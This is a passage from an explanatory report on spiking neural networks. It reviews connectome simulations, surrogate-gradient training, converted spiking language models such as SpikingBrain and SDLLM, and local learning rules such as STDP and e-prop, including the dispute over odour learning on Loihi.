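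The map leaves out too much. It shows where synapses are, but not how strong they are, and often not whether they excite or inhibit. The worm's signals are also mostly graded rather than spikes, so a standard spiking model fits them badly. The neurons also influence one another through chemicals that drift between cells outside synapses. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues at Princeton stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses differed from what they expected from the anatomy, partly because of these chemicals.

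Modellers have made some progress by adding what the map lacks. In 2024, a Chinese team published BAAIWorm, which combines a detailed model of the worm's nervous system with a simulated body in a simulated fluid. The simulated worm wriggles toward an attractive target in a zigzag, as a real worm does. To achieve this, the team had to add the body and fit the strengths of the connections to recordings of neural activity.

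The worm gives reason to doubt that copying a brain's wiring will be enough, and the fly partly answers that doubt. The fly's sugar response follows a fairly short path from the senses to the muscles, and most of the neurons along it spike. Behaviour that depends on memory, mood or the body's internal state will probably be much harder to reproduce from a connectome.

### Spaun: eight tasks with 2.5 million neurons

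In 2012, the same year as Compass, Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada presented Spaun, the spiking network with the widest range of abilities from this period. They did not copy its connections from a wiring diagram. Spaun has 2.5 million spiking neurons, a simple eye that receives images of digits and symbols, and a simulated arm that writes the answers.

Spaun performs eight tasks. It can copy a handwritten digit, recognize one, remember a list, count, answer questions about a list, learn by trial and error which of several choices gives the most reward, work out the pattern in a series of examples, and complete a sequence like those in intelligence tests. A symbol at the start indicates the task, and the researchers don't change the network between tasks. Spaun also makes some human-like mistakes, such as being more likely to forget items in the middle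 of a long list.

Eliasmith's group designed these abilities by deciding what each set of neurons should represent, such as the shape of a digit or its position in a list, and what calculation each connection should perform. A program then worked out the synaptic weights that would make the spiking neurons approximate each calculation. The parts correspond loosely to regions of the brain, such as the visual cortex and the basal ganglia, which help select actions. Apart from the trial-and-error task, Spaun learned little from its own experience, and it couldn't perform a ninth task unless somebody built in the ability.

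Spaun isn't generally intelligent, and today's language models can do far more. But Compass's largest run, which had about 200,000 times as many neurons as Spaun, performed no task.

### Size without specific wiring

Across these simulations, the number of neurons in a network had almost no relation to what it could do. The networks that did something useful had wiring specific to that task, which came from evolution, from designers or from fitting a model to data. The largest networks were wired mostly at random within broad limits, and they produced activity typical of random networks, such as rhythms, waves and steady background firing.

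CerebroSim's method of saving memory shows how little specific information such a network contains. The network's synapses never change, and their strengths, delays and targets come from random numbers, so the program can discard a synapse and recreate it from the same random seed when a spike arrives. In a test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Izhikevich used the same method in 2005. The method couldn't work in a network that had learned something, because the learned weights would differ from the random ones and the computer would have to store them.

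By a rough count, the fly model contains more measured wiring than Fudan's model of the human brain, which has about 3 million times as many connections. The fly model has about 15 million connections, each with its own measured strength. In the Fudan model, only about 0.7% of the pairs of voxels, or around 4 million pairs, have a measured connection. The model derives its 47.8 trillion synapses from those measurements, general rules and the fitted settings.

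These runs are therefore strong evidence against the idea that behaviour appears once a spiking network has enough neurons. They did not test whether a very large network could become intelligent by learning, because the human-sized ones had fixed synapses and no body, and most ran for no more than a few seconds of simulated time. That test would be hard to do on conventional computers because they run such large networks too slowly. Even at the Fudan model's best speed, one year of simulated experience would take 65 years.

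## Can large spiking networks be trained to do what language models do?

The human-sized networks in these simulations had fixed synapses, so they could not learn. Nearly all of a language model's abilities come from learning. A developer starts with random weights, has the network predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge amount of text, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. For every weight, this method calculates how much a small increase would raise or lower the error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

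Researchers can train a spiking network with a modified form of gradient descent, or train a conventional network and convert it. The most capable spiking language models were made by conversion. They perform nearly as well as the conventional models they were converted from, but their abilities come from those models and they are only partly spiking.

### Why a spike blocks gradient descent

Consider again the neuron that keeps 90% of its potential at each step and has a weight of 0.5 and a threshold of 1. Under a constant input of 1, its potential is 0.5 on the first step and 0.95 on the second, and it fires on the third. Suppose it should fire on the second step. Raising the weight to 0.51 lifts the second potential to 0.969, still below the threshold. The output remains 0 and the error doesn't change, so the slope of the error is zero and gradient descent doesn't change the weight.

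When the weight reaches about 0.526, the output jumps from 0 to 1. The slope is infinite at that point and zero everywhere else. In a network with many layers, the slope for an early weight is the sum of contributions from each path to the output. Each contribution is a product of the slopes along its path, so one zero slope makes it zero.

### Surrogate gradients

The usual remedy is to keep the real spike when the network runs and use a false slope when it learns. In the forward direction, the unit still follows the step function:

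S = 1 if U ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise

where U is the potential and θ the threshold. In the backward direction, the training program replaces the slope of this step with a smooth bump, called a surrogate gradient. One common choice is

dS/dU ≈ 1 / (1 + k·|U − θ|)²

The bump has a height of 1 at the threshold and falls off on both sides, faster for larger k. So a neuron that almost fired or only just fired gets a strong correction, while one far from its threshold gets hardly any.

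With k = 10, the example neuron can now learn:

1. On the second step its potential is 0.95, which is 0.05 below the threshold. The surrogate slope is 1/1.5², or 0.44.
2. The weight affects this potential twice, through the new input and through the 90% left over from the first step. The potential therefore changes by 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 for each unit of weight.
3. If the error is the squared difference between the output (0) and the target (1), its slope with respect to the output is −2. Multiplying the three numbers gives −1.69.
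4. With a learning rate of 0.02, the weight rises by 0.034 to 0.534. The second potential becomes 1.014, and the neuron fires on time.

The second of these steps is a small example of backpropagation through time. Because the potential carries over, the program treats a run of T time steps as a network T times as deep, with the same weights repeated at each step, and works backward through the whole network. It has to store every unit's potential at every step until the backward pass has used it, so the memory for these values grows in proportion to T. If a training run stores 20 gigabytes of these values with one step, it needs 80 gigabytes with four, which is all the memory on the larger version of the A100 GPU. Engineers can store fewer values and recalculate the rest, but that takes longer. Training is already slow because each step depends on whether the neuron fired and reset in the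 previous step, so a GPU cannot calculate all the steps at once.

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence*, credit surrogate gradients with reviving the field, because the local learning rules researchers had mostly used before worked poorly in deep networks. Their claim that spiking networks can now train as effectively as conventional ones is too optimistic for language, because the surrogate is not the true slope of anything the network computes, and its errors can build up over many layers and steps.

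### Language models trained with spikes

SpikeGPT, which Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues presented in 2023, was an early attempt to train a spiking network to generate text. They adapted the design of RWKV, a conventional network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of the text, and treated each token as one time step. SpikeGPT's units send only 0 or 1, and their potentials persist from token to token, so it is a spiking network in the full sense. Its larger version had 216 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights), about a seventh as many as OpenAI's GPT-2 had in 2019. The researchers trained it from random weights on GPUs, using surrogate gradients. It came fairly close to matching small conventional models at predicting text.

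*Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) measured how much accuracy a design of this kind loses. A scaling law describes how a model's error changes with its size, the amount of training data and the computing used to train it. With a fixed computing budget, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. The study compared these options at a series of budgets and found the best model size for each.

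The best model size grew as the computing budget to the power of 0.56, so ten times as much computing calls for a model about 3.6 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as much text. For Transformers, the design behind most language models, the exponent is about 0.5, and the study attributes most of the difference to how it counted parameters. Spiking models therefore seem to need roughly the same balance between size and data as Transformers.

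Spiking models do make larger errors. The study also trained a Transformer and an RWKV model without spikes at every budget, which separates the effect of the spikes from the effect of the underlying design. Using RWKV instead of a Transformer raised the error by about 0.16 nats at all budgets. A nat is a unit of information, and this increase means that the model gives the correct next token a probability about 15% lower, on a geometric average. Adding spikes raised the error by a further 0.34 nats at the smallest budget and by 0.23 nats at the largest. At the largest budget, the spiking model still gave the correct token a probability about a third lower than the Transformer did.

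The decline from 0.34 to 0.23 is the best evidence so far that larger scale helps spiking language models in particular. If it continued, spiking models would eventually be almost as accurate as conventional ones. But it could also level off, and nobody seems to have trained a spiking language model from scratch with close to the amount of computing used to train a leading conventional one.

Two other studies found that bigger spiking models do better, though neither measured a full scaling law. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) reports improvement as its models grew from 0.4 billion to 1 billion parameters. Increasing the largest model's training text from 0.1 billion to 0.5 billion tokens raised its question-answering score by 1.9%. Even 0.5 billion tokens is just half a token per parameter. A common rule of thumb for conventional models is about 20 tokens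 per parameter, so most of this model's capacity probably went unused.

*BiSpikCLM* (2026) comes much closer to the rule, with 25 billion training tokens for 1.3 billion parameters. Its developers used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to imitate the outputs of a trained "teacher" as well as learning from text. Going from 10 billion to 25 billion tokens raised average accuracy by 3.06% and made the model's answers in conversation more accurate and detailed. Distillation reduces the amount of text the student needs, but part of what it learns comes from a network already trained on language.

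### Converting a trained network

Conversion relies entirely on conventional training. In the classic form, a developer trains a network of ReLU units, copies the weights and replaces each unit with a spiking neuron whose firing rate represents the unit's activation. The neuron should have no leak, and each spike should subtract the threshold from the potential instead of resetting it to zero, so that no input is lost.

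Suppose a unit's activation is 0.3 and the neuron has a threshold of 1. The neuron receives 0.3 at each of ten steps. Its potential reaches 1.2 on the fourth step, when it fires and keeps the remaining 0.2. It fires again on the seventh and tenth steps. Three spikes in ten steps is a rate of 0.3, the same as the original activation. A negative input never brings the potential to the threshold, so the neuron produces no spikes, just as a ReLU outputs zero.

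But an activation of 0.37 also produces three spikes in ten steps, so the next layer receives 0.3. In T steps a neuron can fire 0 to T times, which gives T + 1 possible levels. Engineers often run conventional language models with 8-bit numbers, which have 256 levels. Matching that precision by counting spikes takes 255 steps. Matching a 4-bit number takes 15, and each additional bit roughly doubles the number of steps.

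Developers have two main ways to shorten this. The SDLLM model, from *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, uses signed spikes, so a unit can send −1, 0 or 1. Activations in a language model are mostly close to zero, on either side of it. If unsigned spikes encode 16 levels from the most negative value to the most positive, zero falls near the middle, and an ordinary activation takes seven or eight spikes to send. With signed spikes, zero takes none. The paper reports that in one set of layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 7.52 spikes per activation to 1.78, and the number of steps fell from 15 to 8.

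*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes the other way, which is to give each time step a different value. A spike on the first step counts as 1, on the second as 2, on the third as 4, and so on. The number 100 then needs only three spikes (4 + 32 + 64) within eight steps, instead of 100 spikes within 255 steps. This is ordinary binary notation, sent one digit at a time. However, the receiver has to scale each spike according to the step on which it arrives, which a standard leaky integrate-and-fire neuron does not do.

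### How much accuracy conversion loses

SpikeLLM, a 2024 model by Xing and colleagues, was an early conversion of a full-sized language model, Meta's LLaMA 2. Its units send whole numbers that can take several values, so the computer still has to multiply each number by a weight. With 4-bit weights and 4-bit spikes, the 7-billion-parameter version averaged 60.7% on six question-answering tests, while the original averaged 70.4%. SDLLM, whose signed spikes require only additions and subtractions, reached 66.4% with the same LLaMA 2 model and eight steps.

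SDLLM also converts LLaMA 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with up to 14 billion parameters. The basic method needs no further training. The SDLLM paper estimates energy use from the number of operations and reports no run on a neuromorphic chip. Its results for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 show how strongly accuracy depends on precision. GSM8K is a set of school-level math word problems, and TriviaQA tests general knowledge.

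| Version of LLaMA 3 8B | Bits per weight | GSM8K (% correct) | TriviaQA (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without spikes | 16 | 48.6 | 71.6 |
| 8 steps | 4 | 18.8 | 49.3 |
| 16 steps | 4 | 31.8 | 60.4 |
| 32 steps | 6 | 46.6 | 70.3 |

The model loses more than 60% of its mathematics score at eight steps, while its average on the six easier question-answering tests falls only from 74.2% to 66.7%. Mathematics is probably more fragile because one wrong token early in a solution can make the rest of it wrong, whereas a multiple-choice question requires only one correct choice. Reporting only the easier tests can therefore make a low-precision conversion look better than it is.

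The 32-step version recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, although some of its improvement comes from the more precise weights. Conventional rounding without spikes does about as well at that precision. On GSM8K, the original 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 scored 22.7%, compared with 21.8% for a standard 6-bit version and 21.5% for the SDLLM version.

### SpikingBrain

The largest of these models come from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The first two SpikingBrain models have 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, and both began as Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional model that Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens. Pan and colleagues trained them on about 150 billion more, using hundreds of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX.

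Most of this training was to repair the effects of changing the model's attention, a change that has nothing to do with spikes. In a standard Transformer, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which becomes very slow in long texts. SpikingBrain mostly uses forms of attention that need less computation because they look at only the recent text or keep a compressed summary. The paper's headline figure, that the smaller model starts answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times faster, comes from this change. The figure is an extrapolation, since the researchers could not run the original model on a prompt that long.

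Its main accuracy scores don't involve spikes either. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gets 25%, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.8% and the original Qwen model 74.2%. The developers built the larger model by copying parts of the original Qwen model many times and turning the copies into a mixture of experts, which uses about 12 billion parameters for any one token. The larger model has ten times as many parameters as the original but scored 73.6%, slightly below the 75.3% that the original got in the same test set-up.

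Pan and colleagues added the spikes afterwards, in a conversion that took about an hour and a half on one GPU for the smaller model. The conversion lowered the average score over seven tests from 70.0% to 68.8% for the smaller model and from 73.0% to 71.3% for the larger. On MMLU alone, each model lost about two points, so the new attention lowered the smaller model's score far more than the spikes did.

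The successor, which has 5 billion parameters, is smaller and better. In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) started from the newer Qwen3-4B and trained it on only 14 billion more tokens, using Nvidia A100 GPUs, before tuning it to follow instructions and reason. On eight general tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 65.9%, while the new model averaged 63.9% without spikes and 63.5% with them.

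The gap was much larger on harder tests. AIME is an American competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, with 30 problems a year. On the 2024 problems, the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B got 23 right and SpikingBrain2.0 got 10. The researchers attributed this to a lack of equally hard problems in their training data. They had their model write answers to about 17,000 mathematics problems and trained it to bring its predictions for each token closer to those of the Qwen reasoning model. Its score rose to 14, which suggests that they were at least partly right. None of these AIME scores come from the version with spikes, so its performance on AIME is unknown.

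SpikingBrain2.0 hasn't run on a neuromorphic chip. Pan and colleagues designed a circuit for its spikes and simulated the circuit's logic gates, using data from the model. For practical use today, they offer a second version without spikes, which runs on Nvidia GPUs with 8-bit numbers and is slightly more accurate than the spiking version.

### How spiking are these models?

Training a large model on GPUs requires calculations that can run in parallel and values precise enough to guide learning. According to Pan and colleagues, leaky integrate-and-fire neurons provide neither because they leak, reset and send all-or-nothing signals. SpikingBrain's units therefore have no leak and, during training, no time steps.

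Each unit divides its activation by a threshold and rounds the result to a whole number. The threshold adjusts to the average size of the activations. If that average is 0.5 and the threshold is half of it, 0.25, an activation of 0.8 becomes 3, 0.1 becomes 0, and −0.6 becomes −2. Rounding has the same problem as a spike, because its slope is zero almost everywhere. The developers solve it with an even simpler surrogate, in which the training program ignores the rounding when it sends the error backward.

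These whole numbers can be spread over several steps as spikes only when the model is in use. The sums come out the same either way, and Pan and colleagues call the two forms "mathematically isomorphic". Converting the numbers into spikes therefore loses no accuracy beyond what was already lost to rounding, but the spikes can't add any ability either. If this equivalence is enough to make a model spiking, any language model with 8-bit activations could count as one.

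The units also don't carry a potential from one token to the next. The model's memory of the text is in its attention layers, as in a conventional network. The arguments from biology about precise timing and varied time constants therefore don't apply to SpikingBrain or SDLLM, though they do apply to SpikeGPT, a far smaller and weaker model.

| Model | Largest version (parameters) | Starting point | What a unit sends | Keeps a potential between tokens? |
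|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeGPT, 2023 | 216 million | random weights | 0 or 1 | yes |
| SpikingBrain, 2025 | 76 billion | Qwen2.5-7B | whole numbers, which can become spikes | no |
| SpikingBrain2.0, 2026 | 5 billion | Qwen3-4B | whole numbers, which can become spikes | no |
| SDLLM, 2026 | 14 billion | LLaMA and Qwen models | −1, 0 or 1 | no |

The SDLLM paper concludes that the model lays a foundation for "neuromorphic general intelligence". Its results support a narrower claim, that additions driven by spikes can reproduce most of what a conventional model has learned. Independent confirmation would help, since Guoqi Li of the Chinese Academy of Sciences co-authored the papers on all four models in the table.

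### The distance to the strongest models

Conventional models of the same size and date do better. In August 2025, a month before the SpikingBrain paper appeared, Alibaba released an updated Qwen3-4B, which has just over half as many parameters as SpikingBrain-7B. In the comparison that Pan and colleagues later published, Qwen3-4B scored 89% on GSM8K and 87% on a programming test. SpikingBrain-7B, tested without spikes, scored 67% and 40%.

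The strongest models of late 2026 are much further ahead. The 76-billion-parameter SpikingBrain scored 70.8% on MMLU when run with spikes. OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023. So on MMLU, the largest spiking model is about where conventional AI was four years ago. No spiking model seems to have a published score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments on which GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

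Most of this gap comes from the choice of starting model. The researchers converted small, openly available networks, and a converted network can hardly be better than the original. If a leading laboratory converted its best model with enough precision, the spiking version would probably be almost as capable. A spiking network could then do what language models do, but it would have learned to do so as a conventional model on GPUs. The DeepSeek-based model on Darwin Monkey presumably learned that way too.

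Language models also have far more connections per unit than the largest spiking machines. By a rough count, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has about 830,000 units that would need to send spikes, each with nearly 8,000 outgoing weights. That is more than a cautious estimate for the human cortex, and about 70 times as many as Hala Point has at full capacity. The model would use about 5% of Hala Point's synapses but less than 0.1% of its neurons, so a machine for running language models would need far more synapses long before it needed more neurons.

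## Can a spiking machine learn from its own experience, as an animal does?

The language models in the previous section learned on GPUs, and their weights stay fixed while people use them. Animals learn as they act, with no separate training phase. Many advocates, including Intel and Shankar et al., want spiking machines to keep learning this way. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites the weights that stored earlier learning.

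Neuromorphic chips keep each weight beside the circuits that use it, so they can change the weight in place if the change depends only on signals available at that synapse. A rule that meets this condition is called a local learning rule. Networks of up to a few thousand neurons have learned real tasks with such rules, but conventional methods usually do as well or better, and nobody has shown that a local rule can make good use of a billion neurons.

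### Spike-timing-dependent plasticity

The best-known local rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which changes a synapse according to the order and spacing of the spikes on its two sides. Cheng and colleagues give the standard form:

Δw = A₊ · e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

Here Δw is the change in the weight, and Δt is the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's. A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the time between the spikes grows.

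For example, a weight might start at 0.5, with both A values at 0.01 and both τ values at 20 milliseconds. If the sending neuron fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one, the weight rises by 0.01 × e^(−0.5), or 0.0061, to 0.5061. If it fires 10 milliseconds after, the weight falls to 0.4939. At a spacing of 60 milliseconds, the change is only 0.0005.

When a neuron repeatedly receives similar inputs, STDP concentrates the strong weights on the inputs that regularly fire early, as Masquelier and Thorpe (2007) explain in *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features through Spike Timing Dependent Plasticity*. The neuron thus learns to detect a recurring pattern without a teacher. But the STDP formula has no term for whether detecting that pattern is useful.

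*Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity* (Diehl and Cook, 2015) applied a version of the rule to MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Each of an image's 784 pixels drove one input neuron, which fired faster when the pixel was brighter. Every input neuron connected to every neuron in a second layer. Whenever a second-layer neuron fired, it triggered inhibition of all the others in that layer, so the neurons competed and came to specialize in different shapes. Firing also raised a neuron's threshold, which kept the same few neurons from winning every time.

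After training, each neuron's weights resembled a typical image of a digit. Diehl and Cook used the labels only at this point, to record which digit each neuron responded to most. The network classified 82.9% of test images correctly with 100 neurons in the second layer, and 95.0% with 6,400. That was a good result for a network that learned without labels, although conventional networks trained with labels had passed 99% by the late 1990s.

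The network is essentially one layer of templates. Harder problems need several layers that build on one another, and these have been difficult to train with rules like STDP. Researchers are still extending the 2015 design. *C-SOM SNN* (2026), for example, changes how the neurons inhibit one another.

### The credit-assignment problem

When a network makes a mistake, a learning rule has to change the synapses that contributed to it and leave the others alone. This is the credit-assignment problem. The problem is fairly easy for a synapse onto an output neuron, where the error is directly visible. The effect of a synapse several layers back depends on all the connections between it and the output, and perhaps on what the neurons in between do half a second later.

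Backpropagation through time solves the problem, but it needs the weights of later connections and a record of each neuron's past states, and neither is available at a single synapse. In *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* (2020), Bellec, Scherr and colleagues consider it very unlikely that brains learn this way.

Three-factor rules offer a simpler approach, which Korcsak-Gorzo, Espinoza Valverde and colleagues (2025) describe in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks*. The first two factors are the activity of the sending and receiving neurons. Together they leave a temporary mark at the synapse, called an eligibility trace. The third factor is a signal from elsewhere, such as a reward, which turns the trace into a lasting change:

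Δw = η · M · e

where η is the learning rate, M the signal and e the trace. Suppose the two spikes 10 milliseconds apart add 0.0061 to the trace instead of changing the weight directly, and the trace fades with a time constant of one second. If a reward of 1 arrives two seconds later, the trace has shrunk to 0.0008. With η = 1, the weight rises by that amount. Without a reward it stays the same, and a punishment of −1 lowers it.

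The brain has plausible counterparts for both parts. Bellec and colleagues point to calcium ions and certain enzymes, which preserve traces of recent activity inside a neuron, and to dopamine, which carries information about the results of behaviour.

A single reward signal shared by all synapses becomes less useful as the network grows. If 10,000 neurons fire partly at random and affect the reward equally, the combined effect of the others in any one trial is about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) as large as one neuron's. Averaging reduces this noise only with the square root of the number of trials, so it takes about 10,000 trials for one neuron's effect to match the remaining noise. A billion neurons would need a billion trials, which is more than 30 years at one per second. Real networks are less uniform, but Bellec and colleagues also describe noise as the main limit on earlier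 three-factor rules that learn from rewards.

### E-prop

Eligibility propagation, or e-prop, improves on a shared reward by giving each neuron its own learning signal. Bellec and colleagues proved that the slope of the error with respect to a weight equals a sum over time steps:

slope = Σ L[t] · e[t]

The trace e[t] measures how the weight affected the receiving neuron's output at step t, using only information available at the synapse and a surrogate gradient for the spike. The learning signal L[t] measures how that output affected the error.

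The example neuron from the previous section, which should have fired on its second step, shows how this works. Backpropagation through time gave a slope of −1.69. E-prop reaches the same number without going backward:

1. The synapse keeps a running sum of its input that fades by 10% per step. The sum is 1 after the first input and 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 after the second.
2. Multiplying 1.9 by the surrogate slope of 0.44 gives an eligibility trace of 0.84.
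3. The learning signal is −2, the slope of the squared error. The product is −1.69.

The two methods give different results once neurons connect to one another. A spike can influence a later error by changing the neuron's own state, for example by raising its threshold for a while, or by making other neurons fire later. The exact learning signal includes both effects, but nobody can calculate the second at the moment of the spike, because the other neurons haven't fired yet. E-prop leaves out the second effect and sends the current error at the output neurons to each neuron through a separate set of feedback weights, which can be random.

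This omission keeps the amount of computation manageable. An exact method that runs forward in time has existed for decades, but its work per step grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons, so doubling the number of neurons multiplies the work by 16. The work for e-prop grows only with the number of synapses, as does the work of running the network.

Bellec and colleagues tested e-prop on a task adapted from experiments with rodents. A simulated animal runs down a corridor, sees cues on its left and right, and must then turn toward the side that had more of them. The network received an error signal only in the last 150 milliseconds of each 2,250-millisecond trial, about a second after the cues. E-prop learned the task, though somewhat more slowly than backpropagation through time. It succeeded because some neurons had thresholds that rose with each spike and recovered slowly,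 which made their eligibility traces last until the error signal arrived.

Networks of 800 and 2,400 neurons trained with the rule also recognized speech sounds nearly as well as those trained with backpropagation through time. Using a version of the rule that learns from rewards, recurrent networks of 300 to 400 neurons learned to play the Atari games Pong and Fishing Derby from the screen and the score. On Fishing Derby, they matched a conventional recurrent network trained offline.

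But e-prop has trouble with depth. When Bellec and colleagues put extra layers between the recurrent network and the output in the corridor task, networks trained with backpropagation through time still learned the task, but those trained with the version of e-prop they tested did not. The early neurons could now affect the output only through other neurons, and e-prop leaves out that indirect influence. The researchers also expect the version with random feedback to fall behind on difficult image tasks in deep networks. E-prop therefore only partly solves the credit-assignment problem, and it is weakest in the deep networks that made conventional AI successful.

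### E-prop on SpiNNaker2

Rostami, Vogginger and colleagues (2022), in *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2*, ran the rule on a prototype of the Dresden chip. Their network had 120 recurrent neurons and about 25,000 weights, spread over 12 cores. Starting from random weights, it learned to sort one-second recordings into 12 categories of spoken commands. It got 91.12% of the test recordings right, while the same kind of network trained with the same rule on a GPU averaged 91.2%.

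Gonzalez and colleagues report that e-prop needed 682 kilobytes of memory for this task, while backpropagation through time would have needed 859. The saving is modest because each recording has only 100 time steps. It would grow with longer inputs, since e-prop doesn't store past states. E-prop's total is about 27 bytes per weight, whereas the Dresden chip's usual spiking software stores the weight itself in 2 bytes. The extra memory holds higher-precision weights, traces, gradients and running averages, so a machine that learns this way has room for far fewer synapses than its specifications suggest.

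The training was also unlike an animal's experience. The network performed best after 22 passes through the same 60,000 labelled recordings, and each pass took about 20 hours. A GPU that processed 100 recordings at a time completed 30 passes in two hours. The experiment showed that the chip can train a network by itself, but it didn't test whether the network could learn new words later without forgetting the old ones.

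### The dispute over odour learning on Loihi

An experiment on Intel's first Loihi chip seemed to come much closer to animal learning. In *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (2019; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020), Imam and Cleland built a spiking network modelled on the olfactory bulb, the first part of a mammal's brain to process smells. The input was existing recordings from 72 chemical sensors exposed to ten gases, such as toluene and ammonia, in a wind tunnel.

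The network learned each gas from a single sample. Imam and Cleland then tested it by replacing 60% of the sensor readings with random values, to imitate interference from other smells. The network brought the corrupted pattern back toward the stored one within five cycles of activity and identified all ten gases. A conventional seven-layer network needed 3,000 noisy training samples per gas to do as well, but did better with more.

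The spiking network also avoided catastrophic forgetting. After learning toluene and then acetone, it recognized both, while the conventional network could no longer recognize toluene. It did so by freezing the cells that had learned a gas and adding 360 new ones for the next, imitating the growth of new neurons in a mammal's olfactory bulb. Ten gases therefore required 3,600 of these cells.

Dennler, van Schaik and Schmuker (2023), in *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit*, re-examined the result. (Van Schaik also directs the DeepSouth project.) They found three problems:

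1. The readings of such sensors drift over time, and the recordings were made in separate batches for each gas over nine months. A program can therefore tell the gases apart by when their recordings took place. When Dennler and colleagues used readings from five seconds before any gas entered the tunnel, the network still "recognized" toluene.
2. Most of the original tests used a corrupted copy of the training sample, so about 29 of the 72 readings were identical to those in memory. When Dennler and colleagues tested the network on separate recordings of the same gas, it failed to identify the noisy samples. After they corrected for drift, it failed even without added noise.
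3. Eight lines of ordinary code solved the original task at least as accurately, and faster. The code stores the ten training samples and picks the one that shares the most readings with the test sample.

Imam and Cleland had also tested samples from other moments, but these came from the same recording as the training sample. Moyal, Imam and Cleland (2024) published a reply alongside the critique in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

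Dennler and colleagues accept that the network can restore a corrupted pattern, and they call its implementation on Loihi a milestone. But an animal that learns a smell has to recognize it on another day, and the original experiment didn't test that. The comparison with 3,000 training samples also looks much less impressive given that a lookup table needs only one sample.

### Continual learning on Loihi 2

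The newest result on Intel's hardware has better comparisons. In *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025, updated October 2026), Hajizada, Rager and colleagues describe what they believe is the first system on that chip to keep learning from one example at a time. It recognizes 40 kinds of household and office objects in videos made for robotics research.

A conventional image network, trained beforehand and then frozen, turns each video frame into 1,280 numbers. The spiking network on Loihi 2 learns only the last step, from these numbers to an object's name:

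1. Each "prototype" neuron stores one remembered set of numbers in its weights. The more closely a new frame resembles that memory, the sooner the neuron fires.
2. The first neuron to fire silences the others, and its label is the network's answer.
3. If no neuron fires in time, a novelty-detecting neuron triggers a signal that makes an unused neuron store the new frame.
4. An ordinary computer compares the answer with the correct label. If the answer is wrong, another unused neuron stores the frame.

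In the full design, a three-factor rule also adjusts the winning neuron's weights after each answer, but that version currently runs only in simulation. On the chip, a neuron stores a frame once and never changes again, so the system learns only by storing new examples. As a result, it needs about twice as many prototype neurons.

After one short video of each object, the chip's accuracy was 55.4%, about the same as the conventional methods. After 25 videos of each, the differences were clearer:

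| Method | Hardware | Accuracy after 25 videos per object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking prototypes | Loihi 2 | 90.0 |
| The same kind of prototypes, without spikes | conventional | 93.0 |
| Replay, which stores old examples and rehearses them | conventional | 90.8 |
| A statistical classifier that tracks how the 1,280 numbers vary together | conventional | 96.2 |

The spiking system resisted forgetting. In the test with one video per object, its accuracy on an object fell an average of 13 percentage points from its peak to the end. With plain fine-tuning, which keeps adjusting a conventional network on the latest examples, accuracy fell 65 points. But with the prototypes without spikes, it fell only 11 points. Hajizada and colleagues conclude that the chip's advantage is mainly lower energy use, and they don't argue that spikes make the system learn better.

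A robot experiment with e-prop used different hardware, which stores weights in phase-change memory, a material whose electrical resistance can be set. In *Rapid learning with phase-change memory-based in-memory computing through learning-to-learn* (2025), a "teacher" spiking network produced the learning signals for a second one, which generated a robot's motor commands. A single update of the second network's weights adapted it to a new task, but this depended on an earlier training phase that optimized both the teacher and the second network's initial weights. That phase might correspond to what evolution provides for an animal, though advocates of continual learning hope to do without a separate training phase.

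### Conventional models can also learn after training

Local learning rules don't need spikes. Bellec and colleagues used e-prop to train a conventional recurrent network too, and it worked well. In the comparison on Loihi 2, three conventional methods also kept learning one example at a time, and all were at least slightly more accurate than the spiking one after 25 videos.

Large conventional models also adapt without changing any weights, through in-context learning. A user puts examples or instructions in the model's input, and the model applies them to the next question. GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, in the set-up that preserved its reasoning state, suggests how powerful such adaptation has become. The model's weights were presumably fixed throughout, so it must have worked out the environments from its own earlier observations and reasoning.

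What a model learns in context is lost when the context ends, unless a program saves it and supplies it again. Hajizada and colleagues add that large models have to process the context again for each query, which is a serious burden for a small robot or a wearable device. The best case for local rules at present is therefore lasting learning on small devices with little computation. The case is weaker for general intelligence, because a spiking learner would have to match what conventional models achieve with in-context learning, stored notes and occasional retraining.

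### Do local rules improve with scale?

Local rules have improved with size in small networks, but no experiment has shown this at anything like the size of the largest machines. The learning networks have been tiny by comparison:

| Experiment | Task | Neurons that learn | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diehl and Cook | digits | 6,400 | ordinary computer |
| Imam and Cleland | ten gases | 3,600 | Loihi |
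| Bellec and colleagues | speech sounds | up to 2,400 | ordinary computer |
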